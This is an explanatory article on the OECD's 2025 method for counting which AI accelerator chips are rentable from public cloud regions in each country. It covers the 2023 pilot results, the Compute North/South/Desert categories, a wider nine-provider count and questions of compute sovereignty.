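# The OECD's 2025 measure of countries' domestic public cloud compute for AI

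## What the OECD paper measures and why it was written

Building or running a modern AI system takes specialised chips, which most organisations rent from cloud companies instead of buying. The chips sit in data centres, but until recently nobody kept a systematic record of which countries they were in. The working paper *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* sets out a method for making such a record. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, published it on 29 October 2025 as No. 49 in its Artificial Intelligence Papers series. Vili Lehdonvirta, Boxi Wu, Zoe Jay Hawkins, Celine Caira and Lucia Russo wrote it as a collaboration between the OECD and researchers from Oxford University Innovation.

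The paper measures which types of AI chip customers can rent from commercial cloud sites on each economy's territory. The method records whether each type is available at each location, and the authors use the results to sort economies into categories. It does not count chips, so a country where a provider has installed a few dozen top-end chips would look identical to one with fifty thousand of the same model. *The geography of AI compute*, the OECD's own summary of the paper, gives this as the method's main limitation.

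### The basic terms

"Compute" means computing resources. The 2025 paper grew out of the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023), which defines AI compute as one or more "stacks" (layers) of hardware and software that support specialised AI workloads efficiently. The definition refers to stacks because a chip needs memory, storage, networking and software to be useful. The Blueprint also acknowledges that its experts could not define a single unit that would capture all of this, which may help explain why a later method would record only types of compute.

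The chips are called accelerators. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. Google has its own kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU). An ordinary central processor can do the same arithmetic, but less efficiently.

Accelerators are used for both training and inference. Training builds a model by repeatedly processing data and adjusting the numbers inside the model (its weights) until the output is good enough. Inference runs the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. One training run takes far more computing than one inference, but developers train a model only a few times and users may then run it for years, so inference typically uses more computing over the model's life. Training usually needs large central machines with plenty of memory, whereas a phone can handle some kinds of inference. A data centre can therefore have chips that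 are good enough to run a finished model for users but not to train an advanced one, and the OECD's method distinguishes such data centres from those that can do advanced training.

Public cloud is computing that a commercial provider, normally a private company, rents out on demand. It is "public" because any customer can buy it. The term is easy to confuse with "public compute", which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, uses for government-funded schemes that give particular groups access to computing. The two can overlap, for example when a government gives researchers vouchers for a commercial cloud.

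Cloud providers divide their infrastructure into regions. *AI compute*, the notes to the OECD's online data, defines a cloud region as a geographic area that the provider designates. Each region contains one or more availability zones, and each zone may host one or more physical data centres, so regions can differ enormously in size. The 2025 paper counts regions, but the OECD has since switched to counting zones.

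### The gap the OECD named in 2023

The Blueprint came from an OECD expert group co-chaired by an Nvidia vice-president, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic and a British civil servant. Its main criticism was that governments were writing national AI strategies without knowing whether they had the computing capacity to carry them out. It found that no country had sufficient data on its national AI compute capacity or a targeted plan for it. The group wanted governments to know how much AI compute they have and need, and how they compare with others.

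The Top500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, is the best-known existing measure, and it shows how hard it is to compare countries' compute. In the November 2022 edition, China had the most machines, with 32% of the total to the United States' 25%, but the United States had the most total performance, with 44% to Japan's 13% and China's 11%. Any measure that counts places could similarly misjudge which country has more capacity. Owners also enter their machines voluntarily, and the list does not separate machines for AI from those for weather models or physics.

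Cloud data were even harder to get. A handful of companies dominate the market, and they may treat figures on their capacity and customers as trade secrets. It is also hard to tell how much of a data centre's computing is used for AI. One large cloud provider, which would not let the OECD name it, estimated that its business customers spent only 7–10% of their computing budgets on AI and machine learning. That estimate predates the boom in generative AI, and the share has surely risen since. In the expert group's 2022 survey, only 27% of the 78 people who answered the question said that their organisation had metrics and tools in place for measuring its own AI compute.

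The third chapter, *Compute*, of the World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025: Strengthening AI Foundations*, published on 11 November 2025, thirteen days after the OECD paper, still describes data on countries' chips, data centres and cloud use as scarce. It gives the same reasons, company secrecy and the lack of a common reporting standard, and adds national security. Lacking better data, the Bank used the Top500 and the megawatts of co-location data centres, which rent space to several companies. By the second measure, which does not show how much capacity was for AI, high-income countries had 77% of world capacity in June 2025 and low-income countries had less than 0.1%.

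The Blueprint proposed that a national compute plan should cover three dimensions. Capacity covers the current and future supply of AI compute and demand for it. Effectiveness is whether a country can use its compute well, which depends on skilled people, policy, research and the cost and terms of access. Resilience covers security, sovereignty, supply chains and environmental sustainability.

The 2025 paper puts only a small part of that list into practice. On capacity, it covers only what commercial clouds currently supply, and leaves out demand and forecasts of supply or demand. It also bears on one of the Blueprint's questions about sovereignty, which is how much and what type of AI compute lies within a country's borders and under its laws. The paper can answer the "what type" part. It does not cover skills, prices or energy use.

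The 2025 method counts compute as "domestic", the term in the paper's title, if it is physically located in the country. The Blueprint had left open whether the term referred to location, ownership by a national company, or being subject to national law regardless of location. Who operates the site is a separate question, which the same Oxford researchers addressed in their own wider count.

### Why count the public cloud

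The OECD distinguishes three kinds of AI compute operator. Governments fund some facilities, such as Japan's Fugaku supercomputer or the machines that European countries share through the EuroHPC joint programme. Some companies run private clusters for their own use. Public cloud providers rent compute to any customer. The paper covers only public cloud providers, and the OECD gives three reasons for this choice.

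Public cloud gives small firms, universities and public agencies access to AI compute, and few of them could afford to buy and house their own hardware. The World Bank puts the price of one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at US$30,000 to US$40,000, excluding the cost of a data centre. Renting is also expensive, but customers can rent for just a few hours. Amazon's cloud charged US$98 an hour for a virtual machine running on Nvidia's H100, compared with US$0.004 an hour for its least expensive machine without AI hardware.

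The OECD also points to the central role of public clouds in developing and deploying generative AI. This is right about deployment but only partly right about development. The World Bank notes that leading developers, including Alphabet, Meta and xAI, buy chips outright to train their models, so a map of the public cloud can leave out some of the world's largest training sites. The map shows where outsiders can rent the hardware, which is probably more useful for most governments, businesses and researchers to know.

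Public cloud compute is also easier to observe. Cloud companies advertise what they sell and where, while private clusters and government facilities often publish little. Market concentration helps here, although the Blueprint treated it as an obstacle to getting data. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold about two-thirds of the cloud market, so a researcher can cover most of it by reading a few companies' public pages. Choosing public cloud for this reason is convenient, and it risks measuring what is easy to see rather than what matters most. It is still a fair reason, because a partial record that anyone can check and reproduce is more useful than a complete one that no company will supply.

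### Does it matter where the chips are?

Although users can rent chips on another continent, the OECD gives three reasons for a government to want some at home: nearby compute responds faster, data centres bring local economic benefits, and a government has legal power over what is on its territory. The World Bank's chapter is a good test of these reasons because it starts from the premise that compute is "highly tradable across borders". The World Bank argues that whether a domestic data centre is worth having depends on the country.

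The Bank's main evidence is trade in cloud services. It calculates from companies' annual reports that the United States supplied 87% of world exports of cloud computing and data storage throughout 2016–21. Over those years China's share rose from 1% to 6%, Germany's fell from 10% to 6%, and all other economies together had 1%. US exports grew by 23% a year from 2006, reaching US$8.3 billion in 2023, according to World Trade Organization statistics. About 84% of that went to high-income countries, 14% to upper-middle-income countries, 2% to lower-middle-income countries and 0%, after rounding, to low-income countries.

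US$8.3 billion is an oddly small number. It equals about 4% of the revenue of the three big cloud providers, and the Bank warns in a note that it may be a serious underestimate. Statistical agencies have no standard definition of a cloud export, and they can miss dealings between a provider and its own foreign subsidiaries. The figures also cover every sort of cloud service, so they do not reveal how much AI compute crosses borders. They are good evidence that countries can and do buy computing from abroad, and poor evidence of how much. For the poorest countries they point to something else, that a service can be tradable in principle while hardly anyone there buys it. (Part of that zero may be an artefact, since the statistics omit small flows between pairs of countries.)

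The Bank largely agrees with the OECD about speed. Latency, the delay between a request and its reply, grows with distance, and it matters for live speech recognition or for controlling a robot. But a nearby data centre can be in another country. A user in Luxembourg, for example, is closer to Frankfurt than a user in Berlin is. Latency also matters for inference but hardly at all for training, since no user is waiting for a reply while a model trains. And in some places the bottleneck is the local network rather than distance. The Bank observes that undersea cables bring plenty of capacity to Africa's coasts, but much of it goes unused because there are too few lines inland.

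The economic case for data centres depends heavily on location. The Bank's success story is Northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster, with around 200 data centres. In 2018 the industry accounted for nearly 15,000 direct jobs in Virginia and, with knock-on effects, for more than 45,000 jobs and US$600 million in state and local tax. Those figures come from a trade association, the Northern Virginia Technology Council, and describe the most favourable case. The Bank weighs these benefits against strained power grids, higher land prices and the tax breaks governments give to attract the investment. Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore have all paused new construction at times to protect their grids. For a developing country, the investment makes sense only with reliable, affordable electricity, good connectivity and enough local customers. Jobs and tax revenue also depend on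 a data centre's size, which the OECD's measure does not capture because it records types of chip.

The legal argument is the strongest. A government can inspect, regulate or restrict a data centre on its own soil, but it can do little about one abroad. The World Bank notes that a country relying on foreign data centres exposes its citizens' data to foreign law and possibly to foreign surveillance. A "data embassy" can partly solve this problem. Estonia opened one in Luxembourg in 2017, with the same rights as a conventional embassy, and Monaco opened its own in 2021. But the Estonian state owns the hardware in its data embassy and uses it to back up government services and critical data, which is very different from renting accelerators by the hour. Each such arrangement also requires a treaty-like agreement between two governments that trust each other. For ordinary commercial compute,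 location still has a large influence on whose rules apply, although a foreign operator's home government may also have a say.

This does not mean that every country should want its own AI data centres. In Premier Media's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth*, a press report on the Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, the Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, puts the sceptical view more bluntly. He says that developing economies need neither large models nor "big data centers" to benefit from AI, and should adapt small, cheap tools to local conditions. The OECD does not really disagree. It cautions against treating its results as a definitive measure of success, and accepts that a country may reasonably build a state supercomputer, make a deal with a cloud company or secure compute abroad through regional partnerships. Its data do not show whether a country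 with no AI chips for rent on its territory sensibly chose to buy from its neighbours or failed to attract a provider it badly wanted.

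## The October 2023 pilot count

The results in the OECD's 2025 paper come from a pilot count in October 2023, so they were already two years old when the paper appeared. Three of its five authors, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, searched the websites of six cloud companies and recorded which AI chips each company rented out, and where. They published the count a year later in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), in the proceedings of a conference on AI, ethics and society, and described it as the first attempt to map the world's public cloud GPUs.

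### How the count worked

Lehdonvirta and colleagues first chose six providers: the American companies Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They judged that these six held the great majority of the public cloud market, both worldwide and in each region. That may slightly overstate the six companies' share, since the OECD later credited a longer list of nine providers with "over 70%" of global spending. The count also excluded local companies such as France's OVH, regardless of which chips they had.

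Next the researchers listed each provider's cloud regions, using its public website and the screens on which customers place orders. The regions are fairly easy to find because a developer has to choose one before renting anything. The list had 187 regions and left out the smaller "edge" sites that providers run close to users. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025), a political-economy article that uses the same census, defends this omission by arguing that the main data centres do most of the storage and processing.

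For each region, the researchers then recorded whether a customer could rent each of five Nvidia GPUs: the H100, A100, V100, H800 and A800. The V100 dates from 2017 and the A100 from 2020. In October 2023, the H100 was the most powerful GPU for training common kinds of AI model. Nvidia had made the H800 and A800 for the Chinese market to get around American export limits, but the US government soon extended the limits to cover them.

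Assigning regions to countries was simple, because providers name their regions after nearby cities, such as Warsaw or Doha. The researchers took approximate locations from a database of world cities. They treated Hong Kong separately from mainland China because it has a partly separate legal system and because the providers make the same distinction.

Finally, they added up the regions in each country and classed the country by its best chip. One region with A100s or H100s was enough to make a country training-relevant, meaning that it offered at least one chip type suitable for training advanced models. A country with nothing better than V100s was classed as suited to running finished models. India shows how generous this rule is. It had nine regions, of which one offered A100s, two offered V100s and six offered none of the five chips. That single A100 region put India in the same class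 as the United States, which had eighteen.

The line between the A100 and the V100 reflects the standards of late 2023. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on V100s three years earlier, but leading models had since grown so much that the V100 was probably too slow to train them, though still adequate for answering users' requests. The OECD kept the same split in its later chip tiers, which put the V100 in a second tier for inference and fine-tuning (adjusting an already trained model).

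The short list of chips is a bigger problem. The researchers left out custom chips such as Google's TPUs "for logistical reasons", although they thought TPUs probably made up a significant fraction of all AI compute. They also left out Nvidia's other GPUs. A zero for a country therefore means only that none of the six companies advertised any of the five chips there.

### Results

The 187 regions were in 39 economies, so most of the world's countries had none. Of these regions, 101 offered at least one of the five chips, and these GPU regions were in 30 economies. The median host economy had three regions, one of them with GPUs. China had 27 GPU regions and the United States had 22. Together they had almost as many (49) as all other economies combined (52).

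China had the most GPU regions but was well behind the United States in the quality of its chips. Eighteen of the 22 American GPU regions offered A100s, compared with nine of China's 27. The only regions that offered H100s were eight in the United States and one in the Netherlands. No region offered the H800 or the A800.

| Economy | All regions | GPU regions | With A100s | With V100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
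| **Training-relevant** | | | | |
| China | 36 | 27 | 9 | 19 |
| United States | 27 | 22 | 18 | 17 |
| Singapore | 6 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Japan | 9 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Korea | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Australia | 9 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Hong Kong | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| India | 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Canada | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ireland | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| United Kingdom | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
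| France | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Israel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Italy | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sweden | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **V100s only** | | | | |
| Indonesia | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Mexico | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Thailand | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Argentina | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brazil | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Chile | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Malaysia | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Peru | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Saudi Arabia | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| South Africa | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
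| Switzerland | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Taiwan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Türkiye | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Nine more economies had regions with none of the five chips: the United Arab Emirates (three regions), Poland, Qatar and Spain (two each), and Bahrain, Belgium, Finland, Norway and the Philippines (one each).

The 2024 paper's text does not always match its table of countries. The table is more reliable, because its rows add up to its world totals. According to the text, only the United States had more A100 regions than V100 regions, but the table shows that Israel, Italy and Sweden did too. The text also lists five GPU regions in Latin America, but the rows for Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Peru add up to six. The table's own total for the European Union is wrong. It lists 34 regions, 11 of them with GPUs, but the member states' rows add up to 29 and 9. The excess matches Indonesia's figures exactly,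 and Indonesia's row is directly above Ireland's, so somebody probably included it by mistake. These errors don't affect the results for individual countries.

The comparison between the United States and China depends heavily on the unit counted. For their 2025 article, Lehdonvirta and colleagues counted the availability zones in the same census. Each zone corresponds to roughly one to three large data centres. They found 526 zones, with 73 in the United States, 137 in mainland China and 316 elsewhere. The United States averaged 2.7 zones per region and China 3.8. China had nearly twice as many zones as the United States and a third more regions, but half as many regions with A100s.

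### Compute North, South and Desert

Lehdonvirta and colleagues named their categories by analogy with the Global North and Global South. The "Compute North" was the 15 training-relevant economies other than the United States and China, which they discussed separately as the two AI superpowers. The "Compute South" was the 13 economies with only V100s. Everywhere else was "Compute Desert", including nine economies that had cloud regions but none of the five chips.

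Lehdonvirta told TIME magazine that the terms were just an analogy to draw attention to global divisions. The categories match national wealth only loosely. Taiwan was in the Compute South, although its company TSMC dominates advanced chip manufacturing. According to the paper, the Compute Desert contained all of the world's lower-middle-income and poorer countries, but the World Bank classes India as lower-middle-income, and India was in the Compute North. Still, the broad pattern holds, since Africa had one GPU region, in South Africa, and no low-income country had any.

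These categories were of interest mainly for what they might mean for regulation. A government in the Compute North could require developers to have their algorithms and data audited before a training run starts at a local data centre, and so influence which AI systems reach the world market. A government in the Compute South could control which systems run on local hardware, but would have less influence over how developers build them. People in the Compute Desert would have to use cloud-based AI systems that companies train and run abroad.

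Rich countries in the Desert have other options, such as diplomacy or building their own machines. Finland, the clearest case, was in the Desert because its one cloud region had none of the five chips, but it hosts the European supercomputer LUMI in Kajaani, which has 11,912 GPUs from Nvidia's competitor AMD. Poorer countries mostly lack these options. TIME reported that Wu worried they would come to rely on AI from richer countries without any say in how it works.

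Hosting chips may not give a government this much power. Developers can usually move a training run to another country, so a country with a single A100 region that demanded audits might lose those customers. The operator's home government may also have a claim to jurisdiction. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, criticise the 2024 mapping for considering only territory. They estimate from public reports that American companies operate 48%, by investment value, of 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States.

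Lehdonvirta and colleagues had conceded the point in their paper, citing the US Cloud Act of 2018, which lets American law enforcement demand data from American companies wherever they store it. In their census, for example, Malaysia and Switzerland were both in the Compute South, but all of Malaysia's cloud regions belonged to Chinese providers and all of Switzerland's to American ones.

### The OECD's headline figures

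The OECD reports the pilot results for its 38 members, and anyone can reproduce its figures from the table of countries. Thirteen members had A100s or H100s: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Korea, the Netherlands, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Four more (Chile, Mexico, Switzerland and Türkiye) had only V100s. The other 21 had none of the five chips. Five of these (Belgium, Finland, Norway, Poland and Spain) had cloud regions without the listed GPUs, and the remaining 16 had no region from any of the six providers.

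The OECD writes that these 21 members "did not host public cloud AI compute at the time". The evidence does not support a claim that strong, because the count left out some providers and chips.

There were 101 GPU regions worldwide. OECD countries had 52 of them, and China had more than half of the rest. By coincidence, OECD countries also had 101 cloud regions of all kinds, so the two totals are easy to confuse.

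### Why the best chips were in the United States

The researchers interviewed ten people between October 2023 and April 2024 to find out what might explain the pattern. Five worked in research, three at large cloud providers and two in policy. The researchers found them through their own professional networks, so the interviewees came from a fairly close circle.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues also asked about the number of chips, but nobody would or could give a figure. The informants said that quantities varied a lot, and that some regions had so few GPUs that only a handful of customers could use them or that only small models were practical to train. They generally agreed that an American region probably had more chips of a given type than a region elsewhere. Chinese regions might have extra V100s to make up for the chip's lower performance. The researchers concluded that counting chips would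 probably widen the gaps. That seems likely, but it rests on informed opinion, which doesn't show how much wider the gaps would be.

Export controls probably explain China's older chips. The United States had barred sales of the H100 to China since the chip's launch, but Chinese providers had imported some A100s before the rules changed. The V100, which was not controlled, was the most common of the five chips in China. One informant argued that any smuggled chips would go to private clusters, since a public cloud that rented them out openly would risk its other business with Nvidia.

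The authors write that the controls "appear to have worked". The absence of H100s reasonably supports this for the public cloud, but TIME points out that the companies' listings cannot show that China had none, and cites reports of a black market. The absence of H800s and A800s is weaker evidence. Nvidia designed these chips to be legal to sell in China, so buyers may have acquired some before the rules covered them and kept them for their own use.

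Export controls cannot explain why Brazil or Switzerland had only V100s. New chips may take time to spread. Nvidia is American and has its strongest distribution networks at home, so its newest products may arrive there first. This fits the figures well, since customers could rent the six-year-old V100 in 27 economies, the three-year-old A100 in 17 and the H100 in only two. The United States had 21% of the V100 regions, 38% of the A100 regions and 89% of the H100 regions.

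Economies of scale could produce the same pattern. One informant said that very few customers do groundbreaking AI development, so it makes sense for a provider to build "a few super units" instead of spreading capacity everywhere. The first large group of companies training big models was in the United States, and providers put their best hardware near them. Developers elsewhere could usually send their training work to American regions with little loss of performance, so providers had less reason to build in those developers' countries.

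Latency matters more for running a finished model than for training one, and moving data over long distances can be expensive. The informants thought this explained why V100s, which were still good enough for inference, had spread more evenly than the newer chips.

Data rules may also have led providers to place some training hardware abroad. Japan, the United Kingdom and France each had as many A100 regions as V100 regions, and all three had significant AI development. One informant said that some European organisations needed to train models on the level of GPT-4 with data that could not leave Europe, and assumed that providers were responding to this need. The evidence is thin, because France had one GPU region and the United Kingdom two, while Germany had more V100 regions than A100 regions. Ireland and the Netherlands also had relatively advanced chips, which the authors tentatively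 attributed to their role as infrastructure hubs for some of the big providers.

If chips take time to spread, other countries should catch up. If economies of scale are the main cause, the concentration could last for decades, as it has in many other industries. A count from a single month cannot show which explanation is right. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the wider count in 2025 found training hardware in 24 countries, up from 17 in the pilot. However, a wider search would probably have found more countries even if nothing had changed.

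## The 2025 method and the wider count of nine providers

The OECD's 2025 method is the same as the pilot's, except that it adds three European providers, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud, to the six American and Chinese ones. The OECD estimates that these nine companies receive over 70% of the world's spending on public cloud.

The OECD's summary of the paper, however, gives only the pilot's October 2023 results from six providers. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, the researchers behind the pilot, had already released a count of all nine providers in *AI Compute Sovereignty* in June 2025, four months before the OECD paper came out.

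### What the OECD claims for the method

The OECD lists four advantages over other data sources: reliability, availability, transparency and limited cost. The last three are hard to dispute, since a small team can cover the world from public listings. Reliability is less certain. A provider has little reason to advertise a chip it doesn't have, so the listings are probably accurate about what exists, but they don't guarantee that a new customer can rent the chip this month.

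The OECD's 70% figure for the nine providers is also uncertain. In their April 2025 article on cloud ownership, Lehdonvirta and colleagues estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone had roughly 70% of the market for on-demand cloud infrastructure, and that the three Chinese companies had much of the remaining 30%. By that estimate, the nine providers would have nearly the whole market. The two estimates presumably define the market differently. If the OECD's is more accurate, almost 30% of spending may go to companies that the method leaves out. Both figures cover cloud services in general, so a company's share of AI chips could be quite different.

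The OECD warns against treating the results as a definitive measure of success, partly because countries want compute for different purposes. One government may want to "scale up", which means having enough AI compute to develop frontier models, while another may want to "scale out", so that more students, researchers and businesses can use it. A modest cluster of good chips could be plenty for the second government but useless to the first. The warning is sensible, but it is in tension with the OECD's plans to help governments benchmark their infrastructure and to put the data into an index. People who see their country's score will assume that higher is better, despite the caveats.

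For later rounds, the OECD planned to automate data collection, track more types of chip, and add more providers and other AI infrastructure. It has since automated the collection, which makes frequent counts practical. But whenever the list of chips or providers grows, the new totals are no longer comparable with the old ones, as is already the case with the nine-provider count.

### What the nine-provider count found

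Hawkins and colleagues counted three companies each from the United States, China and Europe. ITPro reports that these nine companies make up 78% of global spending on cloud infrastructure. Hawkins and colleagues accepted that the European companies are minor players worldwide, but thought they mattered in Europe, where governments are trying to support local providers. The data describe the end of 2024, according to a New York Times report reprinted in the NZ Herald.

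| | Pilot count (October 2023) | Nine-provider count (end of 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with accelerators | 101 | 132 |
| Economies hosting accelerators | 30 | 33 |
| Training-relevant economies | 17 | 24 |
| Economies suited only to inference | 13 | 9 |
| Accelerator regions in the United States | 22 | 26 |
| Accelerator regions in China | 27 | 22 |
| Accelerator regions in the European Union | 9 | 27 |

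The pilot's European Union figure used here is the sum of the member states' rows, because the printed total is wrong. For the wider count, the New York Times and *Just 32 countries have an AI data center* (Keegan, 2025) reported 32 host countries, while the table lists 33. The missing country may be Hong Kong, which the pilot treated separately from mainland China, or the press reports may have relied on a draft that the researchers later revised.

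The number of accelerator regions changed most in the European Union, where it was three times the pilot's figure. The three European companies added to the count ran only six accelerator regions in total, so at least 12 of the EU's 18 extra regions must belong to American or Chinese providers. The pilot had found 20 EU cloud regions with none of the five chips it covered, so these providers may have installed accelerators at existing sites rather than building new ones. Alternatively, the researchers may have counted chips that were already there during the pilot.

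The pilot covered only Nvidia GPUs, while the wider count covers more companies and includes accelerators from Chinese suppliers. A broader search should only add countries, so it is puzzling that some were lost.

In the pilot, Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru each had one region with V100s and nothing better. In the wider count, Brazil is the only South American country left. It is not clear whether the providers stopped offering V100s in the other three countries or the researchers stopped counting the V100, which was seven years old by then. China's fall from 27 accelerator regions to 22 fits both explanations, since 19 of its regions had offered V100s. If the researchers did stop counting V100s, they still counted some weaker chips, because nine countries remained in the inference-only class.

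In either case, South America can't be said to have lost the ability to train advanced models, because the pilot had found no training-relevant region there. A country that drops off the map can still have AI hardware, since neither count includes a university's own machines. One of Argentina's most advanced AI computing hubs is a converted room at the National University of Córdoba, where the computer scientist Nicolás Wolovick looks after ageing chips. His best students regularly leave for the United States or Europe to get access to GPUs.

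Three countries dropped out and the total still rose by three, so at least six others must have joined. The combined share of accelerator regions in the United States and China fell from 49% in the pilot to 36% in the wider count. Some of this change is surely rapid diffusion, but nobody can tell how much comes from the longer lists. *Digital Economic Security Lab (DIESL) Data Repository* (Lehdonvirta, Kässi and colleagues, 2026), a later dataset, may help a little. It gives the number of availability zones that the same nine companies had in each country each year from 2006 to 2025, which would show where the companies expanded, though not where they put their AI chips.

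### Three levels of compute sovereignty

Governments increasingly say that they want "compute sovereignty", without always saying what they want sovereignty over. Hawkins and colleagues split the idea into three levels:

1. how much AI compute is on a country's territory;
2. the nationality of the companies that own the data centres;
3. the nationality of the vendors whose accelerators are inside them.

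The table above shows the first level, which most countries fail. The NZ Herald report describes how this affects Qhala, a Kenyan startup building a language model for African languages. Qhala rents its computing from data centres outside Africa, and its employees cram their work into the morning, when most American programmers are asleep and data moves faster.

The second level is much more concentrated. American companies operated 87 of the 132 accelerator regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6. The American companies had 63 of their regions abroad and the Chinese companies 19, so American companies operated 24 of the 26 regions in the United States and Chinese companies 20 of the 22 in China. American companies also ran roughly three-quarters of the 84 regions in the other 31 countries.

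The operator's nationality matters because its home government can give it orders. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that China's National Intelligence Law may apply to data held abroad, much as the American Cloud Act does, and that either government could tell its companies to cut off customers under sanctions. To suggest what losing service would be like, they cite an accidental failure at an Amazon data centre in Virginia in December 2021, which briefly stopped banking apps, warehouses and robot vacuum cleaners. They consider a complete and lasting cut-off very unlikely.

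Hawkins and colleagues give the highest standing at this level to countries that have data centres run by domestic companies. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify, partly because all nine companies counted are American, Chinese or European. India and Japan could not have qualified however large their domestic clouds were. The researchers acknowledge that smaller local providers may contribute meaningfully to their home markets.

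The nine-provider count misses many companies even in Europe. *Chasing the AI Cloud in Europe* (Saari and Wu, 2026), a report for the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, covers 19 companies that offer AI cloud services in the EU or plan to. Only three, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud, are in the nine-provider count. Thirteen of the 19 are "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in AI computing, and eight of those have their headquarters in the EU. The sample is small and includes planned services, but it shows that the figure of six European-run regions understates what European companies offer.

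The nine companies also do not include Cassava, a company founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa. Cassava was due to open one of Africa's most advanced data centres in the summer of 2025, as part of a US$500 million plan for five. An African-owned site would count towards sovereignty at the second level, but it would still depend on a foreign supplier at the third level because Cassava arranged to buy its chips from Nvidia.

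Only the United States and China hosted any accelerators from domestic suppliers. Keegan reports that chips from American companies power 95.5% of the world's AI accelerators. That figure is probably a share of regions, because 126 out of 132 rounds to 95.5%. It can't be a share of all chips, since the researchers did not count chips.

China's standing changes most from one level to the next. It ranks second in the world by territory, Chinese companies operate nearly all of its accelerator regions, and its domestic chip suppliers are unmatched outside the United States. But if only six regions in the world had no American chips, at least 16 of China's 22 must have had them. Chinese companies also used Nvidia chips in all but three of their 19 foreign regions, having bought them before American restrictions took effect. The US government has no authority over a Chinese-run data centre in China,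 but it can make the chips inside very hard to replace.

Japan had at least four accelerator regions, but foreign companies ran every one the researchers counted, and none of the chips came from a Japanese supplier. Even the United States would look weaker if the researchers had added a fourth level for manufacturing, because factories in Taiwan produce most of the chips.

Which level matters depends on the risk a government is worried about. Hawkins and colleagues think that attracting data centres can make the supply of compute more secure, at a cost in energy, water and land. It does much less to protect a country from a foreign government that controls the operator or the chips. Under the Biden administration, for example, an Emirati company promised to keep out Chinese technology in return for access to technology from Nvidia and Microsoft. Friendly relations with the US evidently don't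 guarantee open access to chips. Kenya's president attended a state dinner in Washington in 2024, and a few months later the US government left Kenya off a list of countries with open access to advanced chips.

### How much compute abroad do American companies operate?

Richardson and colleagues tried to answer the second-level question for data centres in general. They object to the pilot's focus on territory because the nationality principle in international law allows a state to regulate its own citizens and companies when they act abroad. The US government can therefore have a "jurisdictional hook" into a data centre in another country if an American company operates it.

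To see how common this is, they searched for projects in 193 countries. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", ran ordinary searches where it found nothing clear, and checked every entry by hand. By the third quarter of 2024, they had gathered 775 projects in 123 countries, worth US$360 billion in total. The projects include supercomputers, government clouds and commercial data centres, but none are in the United States.

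American companies had 48% of the investment value but operated only 18% of the projects. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, they had 56% of the value and 27% of the projects. Chinese companies, including those operating inside China, had 5% of the total value and 8% of all projects.

The researchers use investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, which few projects disclose. This is an attempt to account for size, which the Oxford counts leave out. But it is accurate only if a dollar buys the same amount of compute everywhere, and construction costs vary between countries and large buyers get discounts. Weighting by value also gives the biggest announcements the most influence, and some of those projects may never get built.

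Missing data are a bigger problem. The researchers could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects, which account for 36% of the value. Without those projects, the American share of the value rises from 48% to 75%. The figures for China are plainly too low. Chinese companies are credited with 0% of the investment in AI projects, even though the Oxford researchers found that they run 20 accelerator regions in China alone. Richardson and colleagues accept that they probably underestimate China, where public information is scarce.

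In the nine-provider count the operator is always known, because the researchers start from the operator's own website. By that count, American companies ran 63 of the 106 accelerator regions outside the United States, or 59%. The two studies cover different things, so their figures need not match, but both suggest that American companies operate roughly half or more of the relevant infrastructure abroad. The US government doesn't necessarily control that infrastructure. Richardson and colleagues note that several governments may claim jurisdiction over one data centre, and that the outcome depends on enforcement, existing agreements and whether the company cooperates.

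Richardson and colleagues' criticism of the pilot paper is mostly fair, although the paper does mention the American Cloud Act. Their criticism was already out of date when applied to the Oxford group's wider research. They first posted their paper on 30 July 2025, a month after the nine-provider count and three months after the Oxford group's article on cloud ownership. The journal had received that article in December 2023, so the group was studying operators' nationality well before the pilot paper appeared.

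In the ownership article, Lehdonvirta and colleagues also try to explain why some countries host mainly American data centres and others mainly Chinese ones, by comparing the October 2023 census with data on trade, security ties and conflicts between states. Countries that imported more from one of the two powers also hosted more of its companies' cloud infrastructure. Countries with a history of conflict with one of them were much less likely to host its providers, even after the researchers allowed for the effect of conflict on trade. They conclude that host governments have more say than the great powers in whom their countries depend on. That may be right, but the same pattern could arise if cloud companies avoided building in countries on bad terms with their home government.

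## The 2026 data, the OECD.AI Index and the question of quantity

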